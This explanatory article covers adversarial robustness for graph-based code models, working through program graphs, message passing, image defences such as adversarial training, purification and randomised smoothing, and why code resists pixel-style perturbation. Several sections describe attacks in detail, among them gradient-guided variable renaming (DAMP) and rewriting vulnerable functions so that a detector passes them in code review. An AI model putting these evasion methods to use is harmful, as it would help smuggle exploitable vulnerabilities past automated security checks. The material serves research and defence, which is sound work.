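# Adversarial defences for graph-based code models, and how far image defences transfer to program graphs

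## Program graphs, the models that read them and the attacks on them

A graph-based code model is a neural network that takes in a program as a graph, with pieces of the program as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It predicts properties of the program, such as the type of a variable or whether a function contains a security hole. Attackers can cause these models to make mistakes, as they can with image classifiers. For example, renaming a variable or rewriting a `while` loop as a `for` loop may change the model's prediction even though the program's behaviour stays the same.

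Researchers found this weakness in image classifiers earlier, and the best-known defences come from that work. Adversarial training means training a model on the worst altered version of each example that a search can find. Input preprocessing changes or filters an input before the model reads it. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, which can yield a provable guarantee of robustness. Researchers developed these defences for images, where an attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Variable names can't be changed by small numerical amounts, and a careless edit to a program can stop it compiling or change what it does. The question is therefore which image defences still work on program graphs, and after what changes.

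### One small function as a graph

Take this C function, which has a bug:

```c
char read_at(char *buf, unsigned len, unsigned i) {
    if (i > len)
        return 0;
    return buf[i];
}
```

The function should return the character at position `i` of a buffer that holds `len` characters. Positions count from zero, so the last valid one is `len - 1` and the test should be `i >= len`. When `i` equals `len`, the current test lets the function read one character past the end of the buffer.

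The abstract syntax tree (AST) of this function shows how its text breaks down under the grammar of C. The root represents the whole function, with the three parameters and the body below it. The body has two children, an `if` statement and a `return` statement. The `if` statement contains the comparison `>`, with `i` and `len` below it, and the statement `return 0`. The last `return` contains an array access, with `buf` and `i` below it. The variable `i` appears at three places in the tree, and no edge joins them.

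Control-flow edges add the order of execution. One runs from the comparison to `return 0`, which executes if the test holds, and another runs to `return buf[i]`, which executes if it fails. Data-flow edges follow the values. They run from the parameter `i` to its uses in the comparison and the array access, and from `len` and `buf` to their uses.

In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) built program graphs by adding edges to the syntax tree. NextToken edges join each token to its successor, because tree edges alone do not fix the order of a node's children. LastRead and LastWrite edges join each use of a variable to the places where the program may last have read or written it, so the `i` in `buf[i]` gets a LastRead edge to the `i` in the test. ComputedFrom edges join the left side of an assignment to the variables on its right. They also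 added a reversed copy of every edge, for a total of 20 edge types. Their graphs of real code averaged 2,228 nodes and 8,350 edges.

Work on security mostly uses the code property graph, which merges the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and a program dependence graph. Edges in the program dependence graph show which statements use values produced by other statements, and which statements run only if a test has a particular outcome. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) generate their code property graphs with a tool named Joern in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*. The definition varies slightly, as *Representation Matters* (2026) also includes the call graph, which shows which functions call which.

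### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a vector, called its state, and repeatedly updates it using the states of the node's neighbours. The starting state comes from the node's label, which for a variable is its name. Allamanis and colleagues split a name like `classTypes` into `class` and `types`, averaged the learned vectors for the parts, and combined the result with a vector for the variable's type.

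The gated graph neural network (GGNN), the model they used, then applies the following update, here in the notation of Brockschmidt (2019), in *GNN-FiLM*:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(h_v^{(t)},\; \sum_{u \xrightarrow{\ell} v} W_\ell\, h_u^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $t$ steps, and the sum runs over every edge that ends in $v$. The network learns a matrix $W_\ell$ for each edge type $\ell$, so a syntax edge and a data-flow edge transform the same state differently. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small learned component that combines the old state with the sum. All nodes update at the same time.

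A simplified graph might have only syntax edges and the LastRead edge, each in both directions. In this graph, the node for the `i` in `buf[i]`, where the bad read happens, starts with a state that encodes its name and type. In step one, it receives messages from the array-access node above it and from the `i` in the test. The message from the test adds little, because that `i` also started with only a name and a type. In the same step, however, the `i` in the test receives a message from the `>` above it. In step two, it passes its new state, which now contains a trace of the comparison, along the LastRead edge. After two steps, the vector at the unsafe read would differ if the programmer had written `>=`. The name `len` arrives one step later.

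Allamanis and colleagues ran eight steps of message passing. A model that classifies a whole function then pools the final states of all nodes (Farmer and colleagues take their mean) and feeds the result to a small classifier. If the prediction concerns only one spot in the code, the model uses the state at that spot.

In the worked example, an attacker who renames `i` changes the starting vectors at three nodes, and the change spreads along the edges to wherever the model makes its prediction. Rewriting the test as `len < i` changes a node label and the order of the tokens, and larger rewrites add and remove edges.

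It is less clear how much the particular choice of edges matters. On variable misuse, a task described below, *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) reports that weighted edges from a random walk over the base graph helped about as much as the hand-designed ones. If that holds more widely, data-flow edges help partly by shortening the path between distant nodes.

### Architectures, tasks and the models of 2025 and 2026

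In a GGNN, the message along an edge depends only on the edge type and the node it comes from. GNN-FiLM also uses the state of the receiving node to compute a scale and a shift for each edge type, which it applies element by element to the incoming messages. It can therefore learn to ignore NextToken edges at some nodes and use them at others, for example. Brockschmidt tuned a range of architectures with equal effort and found much smaller gaps between them than earlier papers had claimed, so accuracy alone is unlikely to be enough to choose between them.

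A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, starts from the text and uses attention to weight the influence of every token on every other. Graph-aware transformers, such as GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, add program structure to the attention or to the pretraining objective.

Three tasks recur in the work on attacks. In type prediction, the model infers the types of variables and expressions in languages such as JavaScript, which do not require programmers to declare them. In variable misuse, the model is given code with one use of a variable blanked out and picks which of the type-correct variables in scope belongs there. Allamanis and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy on this task, and their model found a bug in RavenDB, an open-source C# project, where the code checked the variable `clazz` instead of `first`. In vulnerability detection, the model takes a function, usually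 in C or C++, and classifies it as vulnerable or not. Devign, an early GNN for this task, combines syntax, control-flow, data-flow and control-dependence edges in one graph per function and processes it with a gated network, as the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes. The Devign dataset, which has about 27,000 C functions from QEMU and FFmpeg, is still a common benchmark.

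Research on vulnerability detection has since moved largely to pretrained language models, a shift that *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) traces, but graphs are still used in more than one role. VulGNN, for example, is a pure GNN with 1.1 million parameters, which Farmer and colleagues built to run inside automated build pipelines. On functions from projects absent from the training data, it scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here in percent) of 18.2, against 17.2 for the best language model in the comparison. On a random split of the data it scored lower, at 40.4 against 48.3. An F1 of 18 is poor for any detector, and the largest of those language models had 220 million parameters, which is tiny by the standard of 2026.

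Hybrids of a language model and a GNN look stronger than either alone. In *PLMGH*, Kaouthar El Idrissi, Zulkoski and Hamdaqa (2026) ran the source text through a code language model with fixed weights, attached the resulting vectors to the matching nodes of the syntax tree, and trained only a GNN on top. On Java250, where the model must recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves, the best hybrid reached an F1 of 98.3%, against 90.6% for the best GNN alone and 89.9% for the best fixed language model alone. On Devign, the best hybrid reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 73.8%, against 70.0% for the best fixed language model and 55.7% for the best GNN. The stand-alone GNNs received only node types and positions in the tree, not names, which may account for a good part of their shortfall on Devign.

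Other systems use the graph to select what a language model reads. LLMxCPG uses a code property graph to extract the relevant context for vulnerability detection. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) introduces codebadger, an open-source server that gives language models access to code property graph analysis. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) lists GraphCodeAgent for generating code across a whole repository. Attacks on message passing do not carry over directly to systems in which no network passes messages over the graph, but an edit that changes what the graph query returns could still do harm.

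### Attacks and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model errs even though the right answer has not changed. The perturbation set contains every altered version the attacker may use. For images, it is typically every picture within some small numerical distance of the original. For programs, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) defines it as $\Delta(x)$, the valid modifications of a program $x$, and allows two kinds. A semantics-preserving transformation, such as renaming a variable, leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A label-preserving transformation may change the behaviour but not the answer the model should give. For example, replacing the number 2 with 7 alters a computation, but the type is still "number". This second kind suits type prediction but would be dangerous in vulnerability detection, where replacing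 a 2 with a 7 might create a vulnerability.

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, changed a model's prediction by renaming one variable. A GGNN for variable misuse had to fill a blank in a C# method named `Equals`, and it correctly chose the field `DestinationType`. When they renamed a local variable in another method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, the model chose `SourceType` instead. Both fields have the same type, so the program with the wrong choice still compiles but contains a bug. The attacker can use any string as the new name because the model builds its vector for a name from single characters.

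An obvious attacker is someone who wants bad code to pass review, a case Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe in *NATGVD*. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, and the maintainers check it with automatic tools, which may include a graph-based vulnerability detector. The attacker takes a function with a known vulnerability, rewrites it until the detector passes it, submits it, and exploits the vulnerability once the maintainers merge the change. Yefet and colleagues add a company developer who plants bugs, someone who gets a classifier to label malware harmless, and a library author who manipulates a code search engine to rank higher.

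Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model itself, or a close copy, and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to changes in the input. Yefet and colleagues use the gradient to choose a new name. They justify assuming this access by noting that an attacker can train an imitation on the original model's answers and attack that. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Rath and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to seeing only the verdict, vulnerable or not, without probabilities. Attacks also differ in their aims. A targeted attack tries to force one particular wrong answer, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

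Robustness is broadly the share of inputs on which no allowed perturbation that was tried makes the model err, but studies calculate it differently. Yefet and colleagues start from examples the model already gets right and report the share that survive the attack. Against targeted attacks, they count an example as robust unless the answer changes to the one the attacker wanted, so their GGNN scores higher against targeted attacks (69.0%) than against non-targeted ones (58.0%). Bielik and Vechev divide by all examples. Under their formula, a prediction that is wrong before any edit counts as a failure, while a model that declines to answer counts as robust. Their ordinary GGNN for type prediction has an accuracy of 86.7% and a robustness of 52.1%. Dividing robustness by accuracy gives about 60% of the initially correct predictions, which is the closer comparison with Yefet and colleagues'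 58.0%, although the tasks and edits differ.

For vulnerability detectors, Rath and colleagues report the evasion rate, which is the share of correctly flagged vulnerable functions that the detector classifies as safe after an attack. The attacker may generate several rewritten versions of each function and succeeds if any of them is classified as safe. When the attacker applied a single rewriting rule at a single place, 17.7% of the functions that Devign had caught evaded it. A stronger search for such versions can only find more adversarial examples, so measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, and a measured evasion rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

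## Adversarial training and input preprocessing on images

An image is a list of numbers, so small changes to it are easy to define. Most research on image defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. In the standard setting, the attacker may change each number by up to 8. Papers write this limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$, so the perturbation set is a small box around the original image.

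### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the box of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If a search solved the inner problem exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model on those images. No practical search can solve it exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations.

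The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value and moves every value by the full allowance $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

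The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the box back to its edge.

Suppose a classifier takes an image of three pixel values, computes the score $0.03x_1 - 0.05x_2 + 0.01x_3 - 2$, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. For the image (118, 60, 200), the score is 0.54, so the answer is "cat", with a probability of about 63% if a logistic function converts scores to probabilities. An attacker can lower the score by decreasing the first and third values and increasing the second. One FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 8$ changes each value by 8 in that direction, giving (110, 68, 192). These small changes together lower the score by 8 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.72, to −0.18, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so equally small changes can add up to a much larger change in the score.

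PGD with steps of 2 reaches the same point as FGSM after four steps, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. A fifth step would take the first value to 108, and the projection would return it to 110. In a deep network the gradient changes between steps, so one long step can miss an adversarial example that several short steps find. Adversarial training then updates the weights on (110, 68, 192) with the label "cat".

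PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box. Mądry and colleagues tested how well it searches by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The choice of attack also matters during training. At $\varepsilon = 8$, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to classify those examples but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

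### From 46% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. These are percentages of all test images, and Bielik and Vechev likewise report accuracy over all test programs.

The standard benchmark is now RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two of them are refined versions of PGD, and one uses no gradients. An ordinary model has 0.0% robust accuracy there, and the model of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, close to what they measured nearly a decade ago. In April 2026 the best model on CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model had only 42.66%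 robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on clean images.

Progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Its newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to real ones. They also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs to predict the effect of more data and larger models. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

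The 90% ceiling seems to come partly from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified. They judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled class, and that 39% of those clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding the 727 raises the model's score to 79.49%. The three people were members of the research team, so the exact figure is weakly supported, but the result is enough to show that some of the answers counted as errors were correct for the altered images.

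### Cleaning the picture first

Input preprocessing needs no change to the classifier. Guo and colleagues (2018) cropped and rescaled images, reduced the number of colour levels, compressed them as JPEG files, and rebuilt them from patches of clean images. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in the same year, also reduces colour levels and blurs the image. It then compares the model's predictions before and after these changes and treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

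Purification replaces the input with a cleaner version made by a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images. DiffPure, the best-known recent method, adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise step by step, then restores an image for the classifier.

Colour reduction can make an attack more effective. Suppose the defender rounds each value of the three-pixel image to the nearest multiple of 32. The original becomes (128, 64, 192), with a score of 0.56, so the answer is still "cat". The attacked version (110, 68, 192) becomes (96, 64, 192). Rounding removes two of the three changes but enlarges the other from 8 to 32, and the score drops to −0.40, lower than without the defence.

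PGD that backpropagates through the rounding step would miss this attack. A slightly different pixel value almost always rounds to the same number, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves the starting image. A researcher who tested the defence only with plain PGD would wrongly conclude that it was robust on this example.

### Gradient masking

This failure is an example of gradient masking, where a defence removes the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

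*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three reasons a defence can leave an attacker without useful gradients. Rounding, JPEG compression and similar operations have no usable derivative. Random transformations change the gradient from one run to the next, so a single sample gives the attacker the wrong direction. Some defences run a long loop inside the model, such as an optimisation that cleans the image, and gradients vanish or explode as they pass through it.

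Each cause has a remedy. For operations without a derivative, the attacker runs the real defence forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many preprocessors return something close to their input, $g(x) \approx x$, so the simplest substitute is the identity function:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

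In the three-pixel example, the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the rounded image (128, 64, 192), gets the same signs as before, and moves to (110, 68, 192). For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For defences that run long loops, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables to eliminate the loop.

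Under these attacks, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs, fell to 0% when Guo and colleagues' transformations were the only defence. A purifier based on a generative model retained 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues retained 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it.

They also listed symptoms that suggest gradient masking. One-step attacks may succeed more often than multi-step ones, attacks without access to the model may outperform attacks with it, or an attack may fail even when it can change the image without limit. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and allowing larger changes to the image may not make attacks succeed more often. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against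 treating these symptoms as a complete test, because some defences that mask gradients show none of them.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker treats the preprocessor, the random draws and the classifier as one system, works out where a standard attack would fail, and changes the attack there. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

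Fixed test suites such as AutoAttack therefore can't establish whether a defence is robust or only masks gradients. MeanSparse is an operator that filters out small variations inside an already robust network. Applied to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record and which Bunzel still reports as the record. RobustBench lowered the figure to 73.10% after an attack with BPDA, slightly below the 73.71% of the same model without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

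The drop is much larger for preprocessing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression or random noise as a defence for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. The agents' accuracy was about 40% against attackers who did not know about the defence and around 10% against attackers who did. The test had only 60 pages, but the confidence intervals for the two accuracies do not overlap.

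Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack, and their true robustness is still in dispute. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) trace how DiffPure's estimated robustness on CIFAR-10 fell from the 70.64% its designers reported to 46.84%, which later researchers measured using PGD with full gradients averaged over random draws.

| Defence | Setting | Standard or original test | Adapted attack | Reported by |
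|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | RobustBench |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 46.84% | Yuezhang and Wei |
| JPEG compression | 60 web-shop pages | 40.0% | 8.3% | *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* |
| Random noise | 60 web-shop pages | 39.6% | 12.1% | *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* |

When the attacker also knows which random numbers DiffPure will draw, accuracy falls to 16.8%. A real attacker usually knows how the defender generates noise but not the particular draw, so 46.84% is closer to what a deployed system would achieve. The 16.8% figure is more useful for separating the robustness that comes from cleaning the image from the robustness that comes from the attacker's uncertainty. Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, from an average L2 (straight-line) distance of 1.08 to 3.64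 with one standard sampler. The purifier therefore does not protect the classifier by restoring the original image.

An attack can look adaptive and still be weak. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA with the identity function works well on blurring and JPEG, which barely change a clean image, but poorly on diffusion purifiers, which change it a lot. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that used the gradients of a substitute network. Accuracy stayed at 69%, although a different attack with half the allowance had already reduced accuracy to 42.15% for the same kind of defence. Thorough testing is rare because it takes so much computation. *NADD* (2026), for example, reports accuracy under adaptive attack on only 512 images, with 20 random draws for each gradient.

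### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing avoids the race between attacks and defences by proving a bound. Lécuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues developed the method in separate work in 2019. On images, the random alteration is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the votes can come from any classifier $f$. If $f$ classifies a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies as "cat", with $p$ above one half, the bound is how far an attacker can move the image before "cat" might lose its majority.

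Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that answers "cat" on exactly those copies that become rarest after the move. For Gaussian noise, these copies fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Along the direction of $\delta$, in units of $\sigma$, the noise follows a standard normal distribution, so the boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The move brings the centre closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the L2 length of the change. The share of "cat" votes is then at least

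$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This is above one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by about 3 colour levels out of 255. The corners of the usual box, where every value moves by 8, are 1.74 away from the original image. Extending the radius to them with the same noise would require more than 99.97% of the votes.

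The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if all of 10,000 sampled copies give the answer "cat", the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993. This gives a radius of 1.60, which still falls short of the corners. The method is slow because it needs so many samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and criticises the guarantee for being only probabilistic, with a false certificate in up to about 0.1% of cases.

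The smoothing proof assumes nothing about the classifier $f$, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Designers can put a diffusion model in front of $f$ to remove the noise without losing the guarantee. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that further training of the classifier raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.00. However, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) says that smoothing works only against small attacks and lowers ordinary accuracy, because the noise obscures the image as well as the attack. For code, researchers replace the Gaussian noise with random renaming.

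### What robustness costs, and what it leaves open

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no exact match was available. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points. More training data seems to recover part of the loss, since the leading robust CIFAR-10 model, which used 300 million synthetic images, is only about one point below the ordinary model on the leaderboard. However, that ordinary model is much smaller and far less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5%.

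Adversarial training also takes more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. One-step training takes less and gives nearly as much robustness to small perturbations. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network on CIFAR-100 reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with a one-step method that adds random noise, against 23.78% with ten-step PGD. When the perturbation limit was four times as large, accuracy fell to 0.00% with the one-step method and 4.13% with PGD.

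A more basic limit is that adversarial training teaches a model to resist the kind of change it trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distances. Yuezhang and Wei go further and say that training against one attack usually weakens a model against other types of perturbation. The evidence from Mądry and colleagues is more mixed, because their model for handwritten digits, trained with the L-infinity bound, also resisted fairly large L2 changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, runs ten RobustBench models through attacks under three distances and claims that this reveals worst cases missed by testing under a single distance. A defender whose attacker can choose among many kinds of change therefore can't infer much from robustness to one kind.

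### Four assumptions about the input

FGSM, PGD and smoothing all treat the input as continuous. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but with enough levels that changing a pixel by 2 or adding Gaussian noise gives a usable value or one close to it.

The attacks, and adversarial training that uses them, also need a gradient that leads towards higher loss. If an operation breaks that gradient, BPDA can replace it only if a smooth function approximates the operation.

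The bound on $\delta$ is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the picture look the same and keep its label. The 727 invalid images stayed within the bound but changed meaning. Conversely, Yuezhang and Wei note that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, although nobody would notice the shift.

Finally, every point in the box is a valid image once its values are clipped to the range from 0 to 255, because any list of 3,072 such numbers makes a picture. PGD can therefore stop anywhere, and the defender can train on the result without checking that it is valid.

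## Why a program graph cannot be perturbed like an image

Adding 2 to a pixel value makes the pixel slightly brighter, but there is no equivalent operation on a variable name. Similar difficulties affect everything else an attacker might change in a program. Attackers have found ways around these difficulties, and their methods determine which altered programs a defence has to withstand.

### A gradient for variable names

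A neural network with a fixed vocabulary of names stores one row of numbers for each name in a table called the embedding matrix. To process the variable `i` in the function `read_at`, it copies the row for `i`, say row 4,817. Row 4,817.3 does not exist, and row 4,818 belongs to an unrelated name. Yefet and colleagues point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the row number is therefore zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD cannot use it to choose a new name.

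Their attack, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), writes the lookup as a multiplication instead. The one-hot vector $o$ of a name has an entry for every name in the vocabulary, with 1 at the name's own position and 0 everywhere else. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, then $E^\top o$ is exactly the row that the lookup would have copied. The entries of $o$ can vary continuously, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them:

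$$\nabla_o L = E\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the name's row, summed over every place where the variable occurs. Entry $j$ of the result is $e_j \cdot g$, where $e_j$ is the row of name $j$. Up to a constant, this is a linear estimate of the loss after the attacker switches to name $j$. In a non-targeted attack, DAMP takes one step uphill,

$$o' = o + \eta\,\nabla_o L(\theta, x, y)$$

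and picks the name with the largest entry in $o'$ (the argmax). In a targeted attack, it computes the loss as if the attacker's chosen answer were correct, and subtracts the gradient.

Suppose the vocabulary has four names with two numbers each, the gradient $g$ at `i` is (2, −1), and $\eta$ is 1:

| Name | Row in $E$ | $e_j \cdot g$ | Entry in $o'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
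| `idx` | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `tmp` | (−0.5, 0.4) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| `flag` | (0.9, −0.6) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The attacker renames `i` to `flag` in all three places and runs the model on the new program. If the model's answer is still right, the attacker computes the gradient again at `flag` and repeats the step. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the entry for `i` would be 1.03 and the entry for `flag` 0.24, so the name would stay `i`. The step size determines whether the name changes, but it can't make the change smaller.

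The multiplication gives exactly the same vector as the lookup, so DAMP does not need BPDA's smooth stand-in. The approximation arises when the argmax selects a new name, because a linear estimate is unreliable if that name's row is far from the old one. Running the model on each candidate catches these mistakes with little compute and lets the attacker try several of the best names in each round.

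Yefet and colleagues ran their attack, DAMP, for two rounds with two candidate names per round on code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from paths through its syntax tree. In one example, the model labelled a sorting method `sort` with 98.54% probability, but after DAMP renamed `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97%. The two graph networks in the study read names character by character, so the attack takes the gradient over characters. It needed up to three rounds on the GGNN and ten on GNN-FiLM, and the search took a few seconds at most. The search can still miss an adversarial name that exists.

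Structural edits, such as replacing a `while` loop or swapping two statements, have no one-hot vector to differentiate with respect to. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel et al., 2020) splits the search into two steps. The attacker first tries every allowed sequence of structural edits, leaving a hole wherever an edit needs a new name or string. The attacker then fills the holes using a gradient step like DAMP's, while keeping the names of different variables distinct.

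They compared this attack with one that fills the holes at random. The target was code2seq, a model related to code2vec, which had an F1 of 41.4 when predicting Java method names. Inserting a print statement lowered the F1 by 3.8 points with random text and by 10.2 with text chosen by gradient. Renaming a parameter lowered it by 0.3 points with a random name and by 4.7 with one chosen by gradient. Unrolling a `while` loop, which leaves no hole to fill, lowered it by 0.4 points either way. Code2seq takes syntax-tree paths as input rather than a full program graph, but the gradient calculation for names would be the same in a GNN.

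The combined search is also harder in theory. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, the three parameters of `read_at` alone can be renamed in about $10^{12}$ ways. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, while the corresponding problem for images is NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably many harder ones. In practice, attackers in both domains search approximately, so the result mostly means that a failed attack on a code model is weak evidence of robustness.

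### No distance separates small edits from large ones

An attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8, and the picture usually looks the same. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say code has no equivalent of an imperceptible change, and Yefet and colleagues say every change to code is perceptible.

The number of characters changed in a program does not show whether its correct label has changed. In `read_at`, replacing `>` with `>=` adds one character and removes the vulnerability, so the correct label changes. Renaming `i` to `flag` takes twelve character edits and leaves the vulnerability in place. A detector that gave the same label to every program within one character of the original would be wrong about either the buggy function or the repaired one.

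Researchers therefore limit the number of edits. Yefet and colleagues allow one renamed variable or one added declaration, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow $k$ transformations in sequence. One edit can still have a large effect. In Bielik and Vechev's example, renaming a parameter of a short JavaScript function from `hex` to `color` makes the model wrongly predict that the parameter is a number and that its `substring` method returns a boolean. The model also becomes less certain about two types that it still gets right. Their test set has about 120 predictions per program, and in most code models one edit anywhere in a program can affect all of that program's predictions.

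Allowing more edits does not always make the attack stronger either. In images, a larger perturbation limit still permits every change allowed under a smaller one, so raising the limit can only help the attacker. Rath and colleagues applied each of their rewriting rules at one place in a function and then at several. Among the combinations of rule and model where the attack worked at all, editing several places was less effective in over half. This can happen because the two settings produce different sets of programs, and neither set contains the other. For example, reversing every comparison in a function gives a different program from reversing only one.

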